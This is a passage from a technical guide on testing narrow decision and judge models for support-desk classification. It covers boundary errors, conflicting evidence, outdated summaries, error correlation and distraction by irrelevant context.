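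The test itself is easy to generate. The team takes 100 purchase dates, puts each into the same ticket text and varies only the date of the request. It then plots the error rate against the distance from the limit. These invented error rates show four patterns to look for:

| Model's behaviour | Day 5 | Day 25 | Day 29 | Day 30 | Day 31 | Day 35 | Day 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the days roughly | 0% | 2% | 21% | 44% | 47% | 5% | 0% |
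| Takes "within 30" as "under 30" | 0% | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Leans towards "yes" | 0% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 81% | 46% | 8% |
| Misreads some dates | 8% | 9% | 9% | 8% | 10% | 9% | 9% |

Only the first pattern is mainly a calculation problem. Rewording the question may fix the second, and the third needs the polarity test described earlier. With 100 cases per distance, a rate near 44% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is enough to tell these patterns apart.

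The distant cases are worth including even though they look easy. Zhong and colleagues gave Jev 50 inventory problems with only wrong candidates. When they moved those candidates from 1–5 units to 195–200 units away from the right answer, Jev's correct use of "None" rose from 20% to 88%, as expected, but the share of problems on which it answered all three yes/no questions correctly fell from 100% to 84%.

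A random sample of tickets can easily miss a problem at the limit. Suppose 6% of requests arrive on days 29 to 31, the model gets 37% of those wrong (the average of the first row above), and it gets 1% of all others wrong. The overall error rate is

$$0.06 \times 0.37 + 0.94 \times 0.01 \approx 3.2\%$$

Overall accuracy is nearly 97%, but about 70% of the mistakes fall on those three days. A random sample of 300 requests would contain only about 18 from those days.

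For the reviewer question, the team varies the number of objections from zero to five and replaces the other objections with neutral reviews of similar length. The cases with two and three objections matter most.

### Moving the calculation into code

If both dates are already in a database, the question doesn't need a model. Code can subtract one date from the other and compare the result with 30, which gives the right answer whenever the dates are correct.

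A model is still useful when part of the question takes judgment, such as whether the customer has a good excuse for being late. Code then computes the number and adds it to the state. The poker test suggests that stating the conclusion also helps, as in "31 days after purchase, outside the 30-day limit". Code should recompute this line for every request so it stays current.

Dates are harder to handle when they appear only in the customer's message. A decision model can't write a date, so code has to find the dates in the text and offer them as options, along with "none of these". "Which of these is the purchase date?" is then a lookup, which Jev generally does well. But extraction can introduce new errors, because the message may also contain a delivery date and an invoice date, "03/04/2026" can mean 3 April or 4 March, and "the Friday before last" contains no date for the code to match.

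Picking the wrong date can put the count off by weeks, so these mistakes also affect requests far from the limit. If the team repeats the test after the repair, the peak around day 30 should be gone, leaving a flatter error rate that comes from extraction. If the error rate on real traffic is then higher than the original 3.2%, the repair has made things worse, and tickets without a clear date should go to a person.

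With counts, extraction errors are still most likely to change the answer near the cut-off. Suppose a model judges separately whether each of five reviewers objects, with 95% accuracy and independent errors, and code counts the objections. If all five object, the answer to "at least three?" is right 99.9% of the time. If exactly three object, it is right only 87% of the time, because one missed objection usually changes the answer. It therefore makes sense to have a person read the reviews whenever the code counts two or three objections.

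## Conflicting criteria and conflicting evidence

Even when a model finds every fact in a ticket and does every sum correctly, the facts may support different answers. On a support desk, this happens in at least three ways.

One question may contain two criteria. Suppose a manager asks "Is this a good reply?" and cares about both accuracy and politeness. The agent wrote, "Your refund went out on 3 March, as you would know if you had read my last email." The date is right but the tone is rude, so the answer depends on which criterion matters more to the manager.

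A rule may have exceptions. Suppose a shop refunds purchases within 30 days, but not personalised items, unless they are faulty. A customer returns an engraved watch that stopped working after a week. The time limit allows a refund, the engraving rules it out, and the fault allows it again. To reach the correct answer, "yes", reliably, a reader must track which clause overrides which.

The text may also contradict itself. For example, a customer might write that a parcel never arrived, while the courier's record in the same ticket shows a signature. Neither "yes" nor "no" is a safe answer to "Did the parcel arrive?", and the support staff need to know that someone should call the courier.

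### What a single answer hides

Suppose a model is asked "Did the parcel arrive?" about two tickets and gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 for each. In one ticket, the customer and the courier disagree about whether it arrived, and the other ticket doesn't mention delivery. The desk should call the courier about the first and write to the customer about the second, but the code receives the same number for both.

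When criteria conflict, the model often picks one side with high confidence, and the code treats the ticket like any clear case. A probability near 0.5 would get a person's attention. Asking for a score doesn't help much, because an accurate but rude reply can get about the same middling score as a reply that is mediocre in both accuracy and tone.

### Judges that pick a side

The obvious fix is to add "conflicting" to the options. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether judge models use that option when they have it. The main test used 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. Of these, 150 are labeled "conflicting", 35 have too little evidence, and the other 100 are clearly supported or refuted. Each judge received a claim and the evidence that the dataset's annotators had collected, so when the evidence conflicted, it saw both sides. It could answer "supports", "refutes",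 "conflicting" or "not enough information".

The prompt strongly encouraged the verdict "conflicting". It listed four situations that call for it, told the judge not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". Xu also tested a version that only named the four labels and briefly explained each. Another test used VitaminC-Mixed, which joins a sentence that supports a claim to one that refutes it. The table shows how often each judge picked a side on claims labelled "conflicting".

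| Judge | AVeriTeC, detailed prompt | AVeriTeC, labels only | VitaminC-Mixed, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 24.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 36.0% |

Mistral Small 4 has the lowest rate in the first column, but it was also the least accurate on the clear claims (68%) and called 18% of them "conflicting". The judges also picked a side on 9–29% of the AVeriTeC claims that had too little evidence. So they seem to underuse both labels that don't pick a side, much as Jev rarely chose "None" when the right sum was missing from its list.

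The detailed prompt helped every judge but probably also produced more false "conflicting" labels. Xu's paper contradicts itself on whether these labels increased or decreased, though its numbers fit an increase. GPT-5.6 Terra gave that label to 9% of the clear claims with the detailed prompt, and the rate dropped by 9 points with the short one. On this reading, the detailed prompt stopped Terra from picking a side on 51 of the 150 conflicting claims and added 9 false "conflicting" labels on the 100 clear ones.

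That trade-off is worthwhile in Xu's sample, where more than half of the claims conflict, but it could be a bad one on a support desk. If 50 of 1,000 tickets contain a conflict, the same rates would prevent about 17 one-sided answers and send about 86 clear tickets to a person unnecessarily.

### Recognising a conflict and still picking a side

A judge that picks a side may have missed the conflict, or it may be able to recognise the conflict but still answer as if there were none. To separate these explanations, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence again in a fresh conversation, without the earlier verdict or the four labels. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both material support for the claim and material evidence against it, and required the judge to quote a passage for each side.

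GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict on 29 of the 44 claims where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. On clear claims where they had correctly picked a side, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. So these two judges could recognise about two thirds of the conflicts missing from their verdicts.

Xu excluded the other two judges from this conclusion. Before running the test, Xu had required each judge to recognise a conflict on at least 70% of the claims it had itself called "conflicting". gpt-oss-120b did so on 56.4% and Mistral Small 4 on 53.8%. If the question often fails to bring out conflicts that a judge has already reported, we can learn little from a "no" on other claims. It is unclear whether these two models miss the conflicts or ignore them.

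Even for Terra and Sonnet, the test shows only that they can recognise a conflict when asked to look for one. Xu points out that they may not have recognised it while producing the original verdict.

It helps somewhat to have the judge list the evidence for and against a claim before giving its verdict. When Xu tested this, keeping the list in the judge's context, the share of conflicting claims on which the judge picked a side fell by 8 to 11 percentage points for three judges, but did not fall for Mistral Small 4. Terra still picked a side on 27 claims, and on 18 of them its own list contained evidence for the other side. Terra also wrongly labeled 20% of the clear claims "conflicting", up from 9%, so much of its improvement may come from using the label more freely.

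It is uncertain how many of these verdicts are wrong. For example, one claim in the dataset says that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. An older panel of three judges answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, and many readers would accept that. When two reviewers labelled 20 of the claims independently, one found three that should count as conflicting and the other found two, with none in common. Xu therefore presents the rates as departures from the dataset's labels and doesn't claim that people would confirm them. VitaminC-Mixed has a different problem, because its sentences come from Wikipedia pages before and after an edit, and in some cases the later one may just be an update.

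A support desk that adds a "conflicting" option needs a written rule for when to use it. For example, the option might apply only when two statements about the same parcel cannot both be true, and not when a customer's complaint is vague.

### Following an outdated summary

Xu didn't test any decision models, and all four judges wrote a short justification before the verdict, which a decision model cannot do. Yang and colleagues tested Jev itself. They added a one-line summary of a person's current projects to the logs described earlier. When the summary was correct, Jev answered every question about the final state correctly. They then used an outdated summary that left out the person's last change, so it contradicted the log.

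When the outdated state was among the options, Jev chose it in 61–100% of cases, depending on the length of the log and the number of changes. The rate rose with log length, from 68% at 1,000 tokens to 93% at 20,000.

Asking Jev to check the summary did not solve the problem. It accepted 91% of correct summaries but rejected only 62% of outdated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Jev rejected at most 7% of summaries that left out one of two changes in a log of 16,000 to 20,000 tokens.

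Shorter logs allow a comparison with other models. These results cover contexts of up to 8,000 tokens (4,000 for Kev-27B):

| Model | Right final state despite an outdated summary | Outdated summaries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 58% | 70% |
| OpenJev-27B | 66% | 56% |
| Kev-27B | 60% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, one pass | 42% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning first | 83% | 95% |

A high rejection rate on outdated summaries does not show that a model can tell them from correct ones. Qwen3.5-4B-Base rejected 98% of outdated summaries, but it also rejected 98% of correct ones. When Yang and colleagues averaged accuracy on correct and outdated summaries, no decision model exceeded 85%.

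Many support tickets contain summaries like these. For example, a program might write "Current plan: Plus" at the top of a ticket one night, and a message further down might confirm that the customer downgraded the next morning. As with the computed number of days, code should regenerate this line for every request or omit it. Jev's confidence can't replace this step because it does not reveal these errors.

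### Splitting the question

There is good reason not to ask a model for the final decision in one pass when rules have exceptions. *ThinkJev* (2026) tested decisions that take several steps, including chained rules and stacked negation, and found a single pass insufficient. Even when Qwen3.5-27B reasoned first, it got only 87.5% right. Jev also skipped rules in the priority lists described earlier, which also suggests that one pass is not enough.

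TypeSafe AI's advice to split such questions is easy to apply to the engraved watch. Code checks whether the purchase was made within 30 days, and the model answers two questions: "Is the item personalised?" and "Does the customer report a fault?" The code then allows a refund if the purchase is recent enough and the item is either faulty or not personalised. The order of the exceptions is now explicit in the code, so the model no longer has to work it out.

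For the parcel, the model can answer two separate questions: "Does anything in the ticket indicate that the parcel arrived?" and "Does anything in the ticket indicate that it did not arrive?"

| Evidence that it arrived | Evidence that it did not | Result in code |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Arrived |
| No | Yes | Did not arrive |
| Yes | Yes | Conflicting |
| No | No | Not enough information |

The model no longer has to choose the "conflicting" label, because the code produces it from two simpler answers.

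One encouraging result comes second-hand from the blog techtrenches.dev. An engineer used Jev as a gate that decides whether a shell command may run. Splitting one vague judgment into separate questions and combining the answers in code cut false positives from 14.5% to 1.8% on 130 hand-assembled commands. If the percentages refer to the harmless commands, they fit a drop from 8 mistakes to 1 out of 55, or from 16 to 2 out of 110.

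The engineer did not run the same split questions through a conventional classifier or a chat model, so the result doesn't show that Jev was responsible for the low error rate. Another model might have done as well. The result is better evidence about splitting, but a comparison with a single question that spells out all the criteria would still be useful. Writing separate questions forces the writer to define what "dangerous" means, and the clearer definition may account for some of the gain.

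The blog also gives no figure for dangerous commands that the gate let through. A gate that lets everything through has no false positives.

Xu tested a version of splitting in which Claude Haiku 4.5 broke each claim into smaller claims and labelled the evidence on each as supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient. A fixed rule then derived the verdict from those labels. On the clear claims, accuracy was 39%, compared with 78% for a panel of three models that judged each claim as a whole. Xu explains that the rule could not weight the smaller claims by how much they mattered to the main one. In a customer's complaint, whether a parcel was "a week late" or six days late would count as much as whether it came at all.

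Using the split answers only to stop doubtful verdicts worked better. If the smaller claims showed mixed evidence, the code changed a "supports" or "refutes" verdict to "conflicting". Otherwise the panel's verdict stood. This reduced the share of conflicting claims given a one-sided verdict from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on the clear claims from 78% to 65%.

Splitting therefore suits a rule that someone can write down completely, like the refund policy. If the answer depends on how much each part matters in a particular case, a fixed rule may do worse than the original question.

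### Keeping the answers separate

When a judge reads several criteria in one prompt, its verdict on one can depend on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. An ideal judge would give the same verdict on a criterion $r$ whichever other criteria came with it. If $M(c, R)[r]$ is the verdict on $r$ for a conversation $c$ and a set of criteria $R$, then

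$$M(c,R)[r] = M(c,R')[r]$$

for any two sets $R$ and $R'$ that contain $r$. A team can test this by asking about politeness alone, and then again together with accuracy. If the politeness verdict changes when only the set of criteria has changed, the model is letting the criteria influence each other.

Users cannot inspect how Jev isolates its questions, but *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith et al., 2026) describes an open design that guarantees isolation. In a transformer, each part of the input normally draws on other parts through a mechanism called attention. The paper's model blocks attention between questions, and between a question's options while encoding them. Each question can draw on the state but not on other questions, so its answer is the same as if the program had sent it alone.

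Some questions depend on the answers to others. To choose a person within a team, for example, the model needs to be given the team that the code has chosen. Antunes and colleagues give two ways to handle this. The program can include the earlier answer in the state of a second request, or combine separate answers with a written rule. Both leave a record that someone can check. The written rule is safer where one exists, because the model may rely on an earlier answer that was wrong.

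### The cost of several checks

The earlier calculation for three answers extends to any number $k$. If each answer is right with probability $a$ and the errors are independent, the chance that all are right is

$$P(\text{all right}) = a^k$$

Eight independent checks that are each right 95% of the time will all be right about 66% of the time ($0.95^8$). For all eight to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.4% of the time.

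Not every wrong answer changes the decision. What matters is how the code combines the answers. Suppose eight checks look for reasons to hold back a reply, and one is enough. If each wrongly objects to 2% of good replies, the share of good replies held back is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^8 \approx 15\%$$

A manager who sees that eight checks each have a 2% error rate may not expect them to reject one good reply in seven. To keep the total at 2%, each check could wrongly reject only about 0.25% of good replies.

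Requiring two objections looks like an easy fix, but it changes the policy. In this calculation, each check also catches 95% of the violations it looks for, and the bad replies break exactly one rule:

| Code holds a reply back if | Good replies held back | Bad replies held back |
|---|---|---|
| At least one check objects | 15% | 96% |
| At least two checks object | 1% | 13% |

The stricter condition almost eliminates false alarms because it lets most violations through. It makes sense only if one broken rule is acceptable, or if several checks look for the same violation in different ways.

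Turning each probability into a yes or no before combining them can also lose information. Suppose three checks each give a probability of 0.4 that a reply breaks their rule. At a threshold of 0.5, all three answers are "no" and the reply goes out. If the probabilities are accurate and the errors independent, the chance that it breaks at least one rule is

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^3 \approx 78\%$$

Antunes and colleagues avoid this by applying their written rule to the full probabilities and deciding at the end. The result depends on how accurate the probabilities are, so the team should check on held-out cases that about 78% of such replies do break a rule.

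### When errors coincide

These calculations assume independent errors, which is often unrealistic. A long, confused message may cause errors on all eight questions. Eight checks with 95% accuracy are all right on 95% of tickets if their errors always fall on the same tickets, 66% if the errors are independent, and 60% if they never fall on the same ticket. Similarly, for the checks that wrongly object to 2% of good replies, the share held back can range from 2% to 16%.

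When a decision needs every answer to be right, errors that fall on the same cases leave more cases with no errors at all. The team can measure this on its own held-out cases. If each of eight checks is right on 95% of 300 tickets and all eight are right on 240 of them, the estimated rate of fully correct tickets is about 80%, higher than the 66% expected if errors were independent.

Second opinions are less useful when models make the same mistakes. If three models are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 99.3% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 95% of the time and costs three times as much as one model.

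*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. It used 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven public benchmarks with human judgments. The texts included learner essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Five models judged the same pairs: Jev, Perplexity's open decision model Decider, and three low-cost chat models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash).

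Jev did well for its price. In 27 comparisons with the chat models, which cost 29 to 325 times as much, its accuracy was significantly higher in four and significantly lower in four. But the overlap on Jev's most confident errors in this study was the 96% mentioned earlier, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the overlap was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

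The learner essays show how a shared error can arise. Jev gave exactly the human rating in 13.4% of cases, Luna in 14.1% and DeepSeek in 15.0%, while human raters matched the average of their colleagues, rounded to the nearest level, in 51.4%. On six of the seven groups of cases with rating scales, including the essays, Jev and all three chat models gave lower ratings on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the criteria didn't state. If so, a vote among these models would only repeat their low ratings, and the team should write the conventions into the question.

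Asking the chat models about one criterion at a time or about all of them together did not change these conclusions, and neither did using more reasoning or more expensive versions of the same models. Splitting a question can remove a conflict between criteria, but it won't supply a rule that none of the models has. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent Jev's uncertain cases to one of the low-cost chat models, they gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

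Voting can also hide a conflict that only one model detects. Xu's older panel picked a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims, and the votes of all three judges are available for 27 of them. All three chose the same side in 14 cases. In the other 13, two judges outvoted a third that had not picked a side. Returning "conflicting" whenever any judge did lowered the share of conflicting claims on which the panel picked a side from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on the clear claims from 78% to 67%.

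### Setting the priority

Whether an accurate but rude reply is good depends on what the company wants, so testing can't settle it. The person responsible for the policy has to decide before anyone labels a test case. If the question doesn't say which criterion takes priority, the model will still favor one, and which one it favors may change with the next update.

The choice of formula is part of this decision. With equal weights, these two replies get the same score:

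| Reply | Accurate | Polite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date, insulting tone | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Vague date, neutral tone | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

A weighted average lets a high value on one criterion make up for a low value on another. That may be fine for ranking replies by quality, but if an insult is never acceptable, the code needs a minimum politeness value that high accuracy cannot offset. The company may also want a person to see every reply with one very high and one very low value, whatever the average.

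When statements contradict each other, the priority rules apply to their sources. The desk might decide that the database overrides any summary, that a newer entry overrides an older one, and that neither the customer's account nor the courier's is automatically accepted. Code can apply the first two rules before the model reads anything. Under the third, a dispute about a parcel goes to a person.

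### Testing for conflicts

A random sample contains few conflicts, so the team has to build cases for each kind. For a question with two criteria, it writes replies in all four combinations and records how often the model answers "good". These are invented results:

| | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 98% | 91% |
| **Inaccurate** | 34% | 2% |

This model nearly ignores politeness when the facts are right. If the company wants replies to be both accurate and polite, the model misclassifies 91% of the accurate but rude ones. If such replies made up 3% of a test set, these errors would lower measured accuracy by less than 3 points.

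For the refund rule, the set needs an ordinary watch, an engraved one and an engraved one with a fault, each bought well within the 30 days. If the model gets the first two right but refuses a refund for the third, it has applied the exception for engraved items but missed the further exception for faulty ones. A model that allows a refund whenever it finds a fault would get the third case right by accident, so the set also needs a faulty watch that the customer bought a year ago. An ordinary watch with a fault is a useful addition.

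To test contradictions, the team gives the model each ticket with only the customer's statement, with only the courier's record, and with both. The team also reverses the order of the two statements, in case the model favours the one it reads last. It then reports the share of conflicting tickets on which the model picks a side and the share of clear tickets that the model calls conflicting. Both are needed because a model can do very well on one measure while doing very badly on the other.

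The split questions need a test of their own, because their answers may not fit together. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) examines whether the probability of a broad category equals the sum of the probabilities of its parts:

$$P(\text{delivery}) = P(\text{late}) + P(\text{lost}) + P(\text{damaged})$$

The equation holds only if these three labels cover every delivery problem and each ticket gets exactly one of them. Suppose one request gives "delivery" 0.70, and another request, which offers all the detailed labels, gives these three a total of 0.45. The results differ by 0.25, so at least one must be off by 0.125 or more. The code can send such tickets to a person without knowing which answer is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right, because a model can favor the wrong category in one request and that category's detailed labels in the other.

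## Irrelevant context

Besides distractors such as signatures and delivery terms, the state may include other customers' records that the same database query returned. Irrelevant context can change an answer in four ways, shown here for the question "Which add-ons does Marlow have now?"

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Length | The state grows from one page to thirty |
| Unrelated text | Delivery terms follow the log |
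| Similar records | Harlan's add-ons appear among Marlow's |
| Order | The newest entry comes first, or the options swap places |

Several of these factors usually change at once. Including logs from thirty other customers makes the state longer, adds similar records and spreads Marlow's entries further apart. If the answer then changes, the team can't tell whether to shorten the state, remove the other customers or sort the entries.

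The idea goes back at least to *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which added irrelevant sentences to school maths problems. The models of that time then solved far fewer of them.

### Taking the log apart

Yang and colleagues separated these effects by rewriting their project logs while keeping the options the same. They asked for one person's final state, and these are the accuracies when that person had made sixteen changes:

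| Version of the log | Jev | Kev-27B | Kev-9B | Kev-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Only the person's own entries | 100% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Own entries gathered at the end, other people's kept | 64% | 100% | 44% | 29% |
| Own entries at the end, essay text replacing other people's | 99% | 99% | 83% | 67% |
| Newest entry first | 61% | 80% | 7% | 4% |

Jev's logs had up to 20,000 tokens, and those for the Kev models up to 4,000.

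Gathering the person's scattered entries at the end of the log, without changing its length or removing any records, raised Jev's accuracy by only 3 points. Replacing the other people's entries with essay text then raised it by 35 points. This removed the similar records but kept the log's length and the position of the relevant entries. Deleting the essay text made the log much shorter but added only 1 point. Jev's loss of accuracy at sixteen changes therefore came almost entirely from the similar records.

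Scattering the relevant entries had a larger effect in the easier logs. Over all logs with 2 to 16 changes, grouping these entries together raised Jev's accuracy from 80% to 89%, and the essay text raised it to 100%. For Kev-27B, grouping alone was enough, so other people's entries lowered its accuracy only when they came between the relevant ones.

The other people's entries resemble the relevant ones in format, in the kind of event they describe and in the kind of project they name. The essays share none of these features. Testing with a log of parcel deliveries in the same format would help show which similarity causes the harm.

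The neighbouring records seem to make Jev miss changes. Jev almost never confused two people, and 137 of its 145 wrong answers in the original logs listed fewer projects than the correct answer. Yang and colleagues draw a slightly different conclusion, that Jev fails to keep one person's changes apart from other people's.

Removing irrelevant text didn't consistently help the smaller models. Kev-4B reached just 67% with only the relevant entries, so it also has trouble combining sixteen changes. Kev-9B scored 83% with the essay text and 50% without it. The paper doesn't explain this difference, and the number of scenarios is small, but the result suggests that removing text may not always help.

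### Does this agree with TypeSafe's warning?

TypeSafe warns that Jev becomes less accurate as irrelevant content accumulates. The Tom's Hardware article *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* also reports that irrelevant information lowers accuracy, but gives no figures.

The log experiment supports the warning if "irrelevant" includes records about other people, but it doesn't show that length alone is a problem. In Yang and colleagues' lookup test, Jev found one person's access code in up to 28,000 tokens of essay text without error. A developer who takes the warning to mean "keep the state short" might delete the long delivery terms and keep ten short records about other customers, which would probably be the wrong choice for a question about one customer's account.

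However, an essay contains nothing about an access code. Delivery terms under a crash ticket could mislead a model more, because "delivery" is also the name of one of the three teams. Irrelevant text may also affect answers about tone or urgency more than answers to questions with one exact answer. The log experiment did not test either situation.

Studies of other language models give mixed evidence on unrelated text. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave safety judges completely irrelevant information along with the material they had to assess. In all four experiments, the F1 of most judges hardly changed, though individual verdicts could have changed in ways that cancelled out. On one of the two datasets, relevant background made no significant difference either, so the judges may have made little use of any context. The other dataset is better evidence that irrelevant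 text has little effect, because relevant background did help the judges there.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) compared the effects of random documents, random chat history and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. Hard negatives did the most damage to most models, in line with the log experiment, but random documents alone caused a 64.2% drop in performance for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The study tested reasoning models, in which a distraction can carry over from one written step to the next, so the size of the drop may not apply to one-pass answers.

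The tone of unrelated material can also matter. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) showed models negative images that were irrelevant to a moral choice. The effects were largest in ambiguous scenarios, where these images lowered Gemma-3-4B's average probability of the moral action by 1.14% compared with no image. Text generally had a stronger effect than images. A shift this small matters only for cases already close to a threshold, but a support desk might still want to test whether an angry quoted thread makes a classifier label a calm new message urgent.

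### Why similar records do more harm

The way transformers read text offers a partial explanation. Attention gives each part of the text a share of the total weight, and a part with a higher relevance score gets a larger share. Suppose the relevant record scores $\Delta$ higher than each of $N$ distractors. Its share is then

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-\Delta}}$$

With 100 distractors, the relevant record gets 99.5% of the weight when the gap is 10, but only 7% when the gap is 2. Having many distractors does little harm while the gap is large, but records similar to the relevant one make it small. The formula is only a simplification, because a real network has many layers that each distribute attention in several ways.

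The 2025 survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that a single irrelevant passage can cut accuracy by up to 30%, and that more similar passages do more harm. It concludes that attention makes some susceptibility to irrelevant text unavoidable. Jev's results with the essays suggest that the effect can be too small to change any answers.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested how the similarity of distractors affects accuracy, placing up to 100 of them around a sentence containing a numeric code. Distractors that contained a code with a different label, such as "backup code", left accuracy at 100%. Distractors that matched the right sentence except for the number reduced it to between 0% and 7%. In another test, with a fixed total of 50 distractors, accuracy was 100% when none were such near copies, 67%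 with one and 33% with two. The paper concludes that $N$ should count only the distractors that a model can confuse with the right sentence.

If two sentences differ only in the number, a reader has no obvious way to tell which number is right. Guessing would give 50% with one near copy, 33% with two and 2% with fifty, which is close to what the study found (0 out of 15 with fifty). So this part of the experiment seems to measure ambiguity more than distraction. The result for "backup code" is more useful, because it shows that a different label can be enough to keep a lookup reliable. Jev's perfect lookups among other people's access codes suggest the same.

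### The order of records

When Yang and colleagues put the newest log entries first, they changed the question to tell the model about the new order. Over all logs with 2 to 16 changes, Jev's accuracy still fell from 80% to 72%, Kev-4B's from 66% to 20%, and Kev-9B's from 69% to 20%.

At sixteen changes, these two small models scored 4% and 7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Scores that low suggest a consistent misreading. For example, the models may have treated the last line as the latest change despite the instruction. With Marlow's add-ons listed newest first, a model that made this mistake would apply the removal of Backup on the second line before its addition on the last line, and answer that Marlow still has it.

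Many email programs and ticket systems put the newest message at the top. Sorting the entries in code before the model reads them takes almost no time, so the team should test both newest-first and oldest-first order and use the better one.

### The order of options

The order of the options can also affect the answer. In Snowflake's *Choosing the Right Jev-Class Model for Your SQL Pipeline*, testers reversed or shuffled the list of labels for closely related payment requests from bank customers. The open decision model Laya changed 4 of its 60 answers, and Claude Opus 5 changed 1. Jev, the open model Decider-2B, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Snowflake's own AI_CLASSIFY function changed none.

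Snowflake sells access to several of these models. The sample is also small, at 60 answers. Laya's 6.7% has a 95% interval from about 2% to 16%, and a model with no changed answers could still have a true flip rate of up to about 5%. Even the difference between 4 changed answers and 0 is not statistically significant (exact McNemar p = 0.125).

Laya was also the least accurate model on these requests, at 81.67%, while the other four in the initial comparison scored at least 96.67%. On broader categories, Laya scored 95.31%. When a model gives two labels similar probabilities, changing their order may be enough to change its answer, so the most useful tickets for this test are those that could go to either of two teams. If order matters, the team testing the model can ask each question with the options in several orders and average the probabilities, though this requires more calls.

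Adding options is riskier than reordering them if the new ones are plausible. *CLEAR* (2026) started with medical questions that had one right and one wrong answer, then added more wrong answers. Each addition lowered accuracy, even for the largest models. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a model that guesses is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. Jev made no errors in lookups among 64 access codes, which suggests that the rest of the drop can disappear when the text clearly identifies the right option.

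### Questions in the same request

If a model can see the other questions in a request, they are also irrelevant context. TypeSafe claims that Jev isolates its questions, which matches the design Hume proposes. The match doesn't prove that Jev works this way, because Hume inferred the design partly from response times and the effects of reordering questions.

The earlier test for criteria that share a prompt works here too. The team can also reorder the other questions, and should compare how often the classifier's answer changes with how often it changes when the identical prompt is repeated.

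Sharing a state has another disadvantage, even if the isolation is perfect. A program that asks eight questions in one request has to include everything that any of them needs, so each question comes with distracting material meant for the other seven. In Hume's proposed design, the main advantage of sharing is that the model processes the state only once. But if the full state has 5,000 tokens and each question needs only 600 of them, eight separate requests contain 4,800 state tokens in total, slightly fewer than the single request.

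### A dose test

The team starts with cases that the model gets right without any additions. To find out which kinds of irrelevant material cause errors, it adds each kind to the state in increasing amounts and records how often the answer changes. The added material must not change the right answer, so a second record that gives Marlow a different current plan can't be used.

Each larger dose should contain the smaller one. Yang and colleagues built their logs this way and also kept the relevant entries at the same relative position, so that logs of neighbouring lengths differed only in length. Prose and records should have the same number of tokens at each dose. A dose of zero means sending the original again to measure the noise rate.

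These invented flip rates are for the question "Which team should handle this ticket?", with the doses given as the number of added records or an equal length of prose:

| Added material | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prose | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Other customers' tickets | 1% | 1% | 4% | 13% | 30% |
| The same customer's closed tickets | 1% | 9% | 12% | 12% | 13% |

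When the team plots each row as a line, the line for prose stays flat, so there is little reason to remove the delivery terms. The line for other customers' tickets climbs steadily, and limiting their number would prevent most of the flips. A single closed ticket already causes most of the flips, so a limit would help little there. Code has to remove closed tickets or clearly mark them as closed.

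When added records change the model's answer, the new answer helps explain why. If the added record is a closed ticket about an invoice and the model switches from "technical" to "billing", it has probably classified the closed ticket instead of the intended one. A switch to a team unrelated to the added records has another cause.

The team should also plot the average probability of the right answer, because it can fall before any answer becomes wrong. In the log experiment, the average had already fallen to 0.93 in the groups with several changes where Jev still got everything right, and it was about 0.5 at sixteen changes.

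Very long states also need a check for truncation, because some software silently cuts off text that exceeds the model's limit. A flip may then occur because the model never received the relevant line. Yang and colleagues avoided this by recording inputs over the limit as unsupported.

A test that starts from correct answers can't detect improvements. Extra text sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, as it seems to have done for Kev-9B. To estimate the change in overall accuracy, the team has to run the most realistic dose on the whole test set.

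As with other matched pairs, the test also needs context that should change the answer, because a dose test alone would not reveal a model that ignores context. For example, the same nine digits might be harmless under the heading "Order number" and sensitive under "Social security number". In another Snowflake experiment, on detecting sensitive information, AI_CLASSIFY gave both items the same label in every pair that differed only in table context.

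### Filtering the state

The obvious fix is to remove the irrelevant material before the model reads the state. When the log contained only the relevant entries, Jev's accuracy at sixteen changes rose from 61% to 100%. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody can pick out the relevant entries in a real log by hand. However, code can do this if every entry has a customer number.

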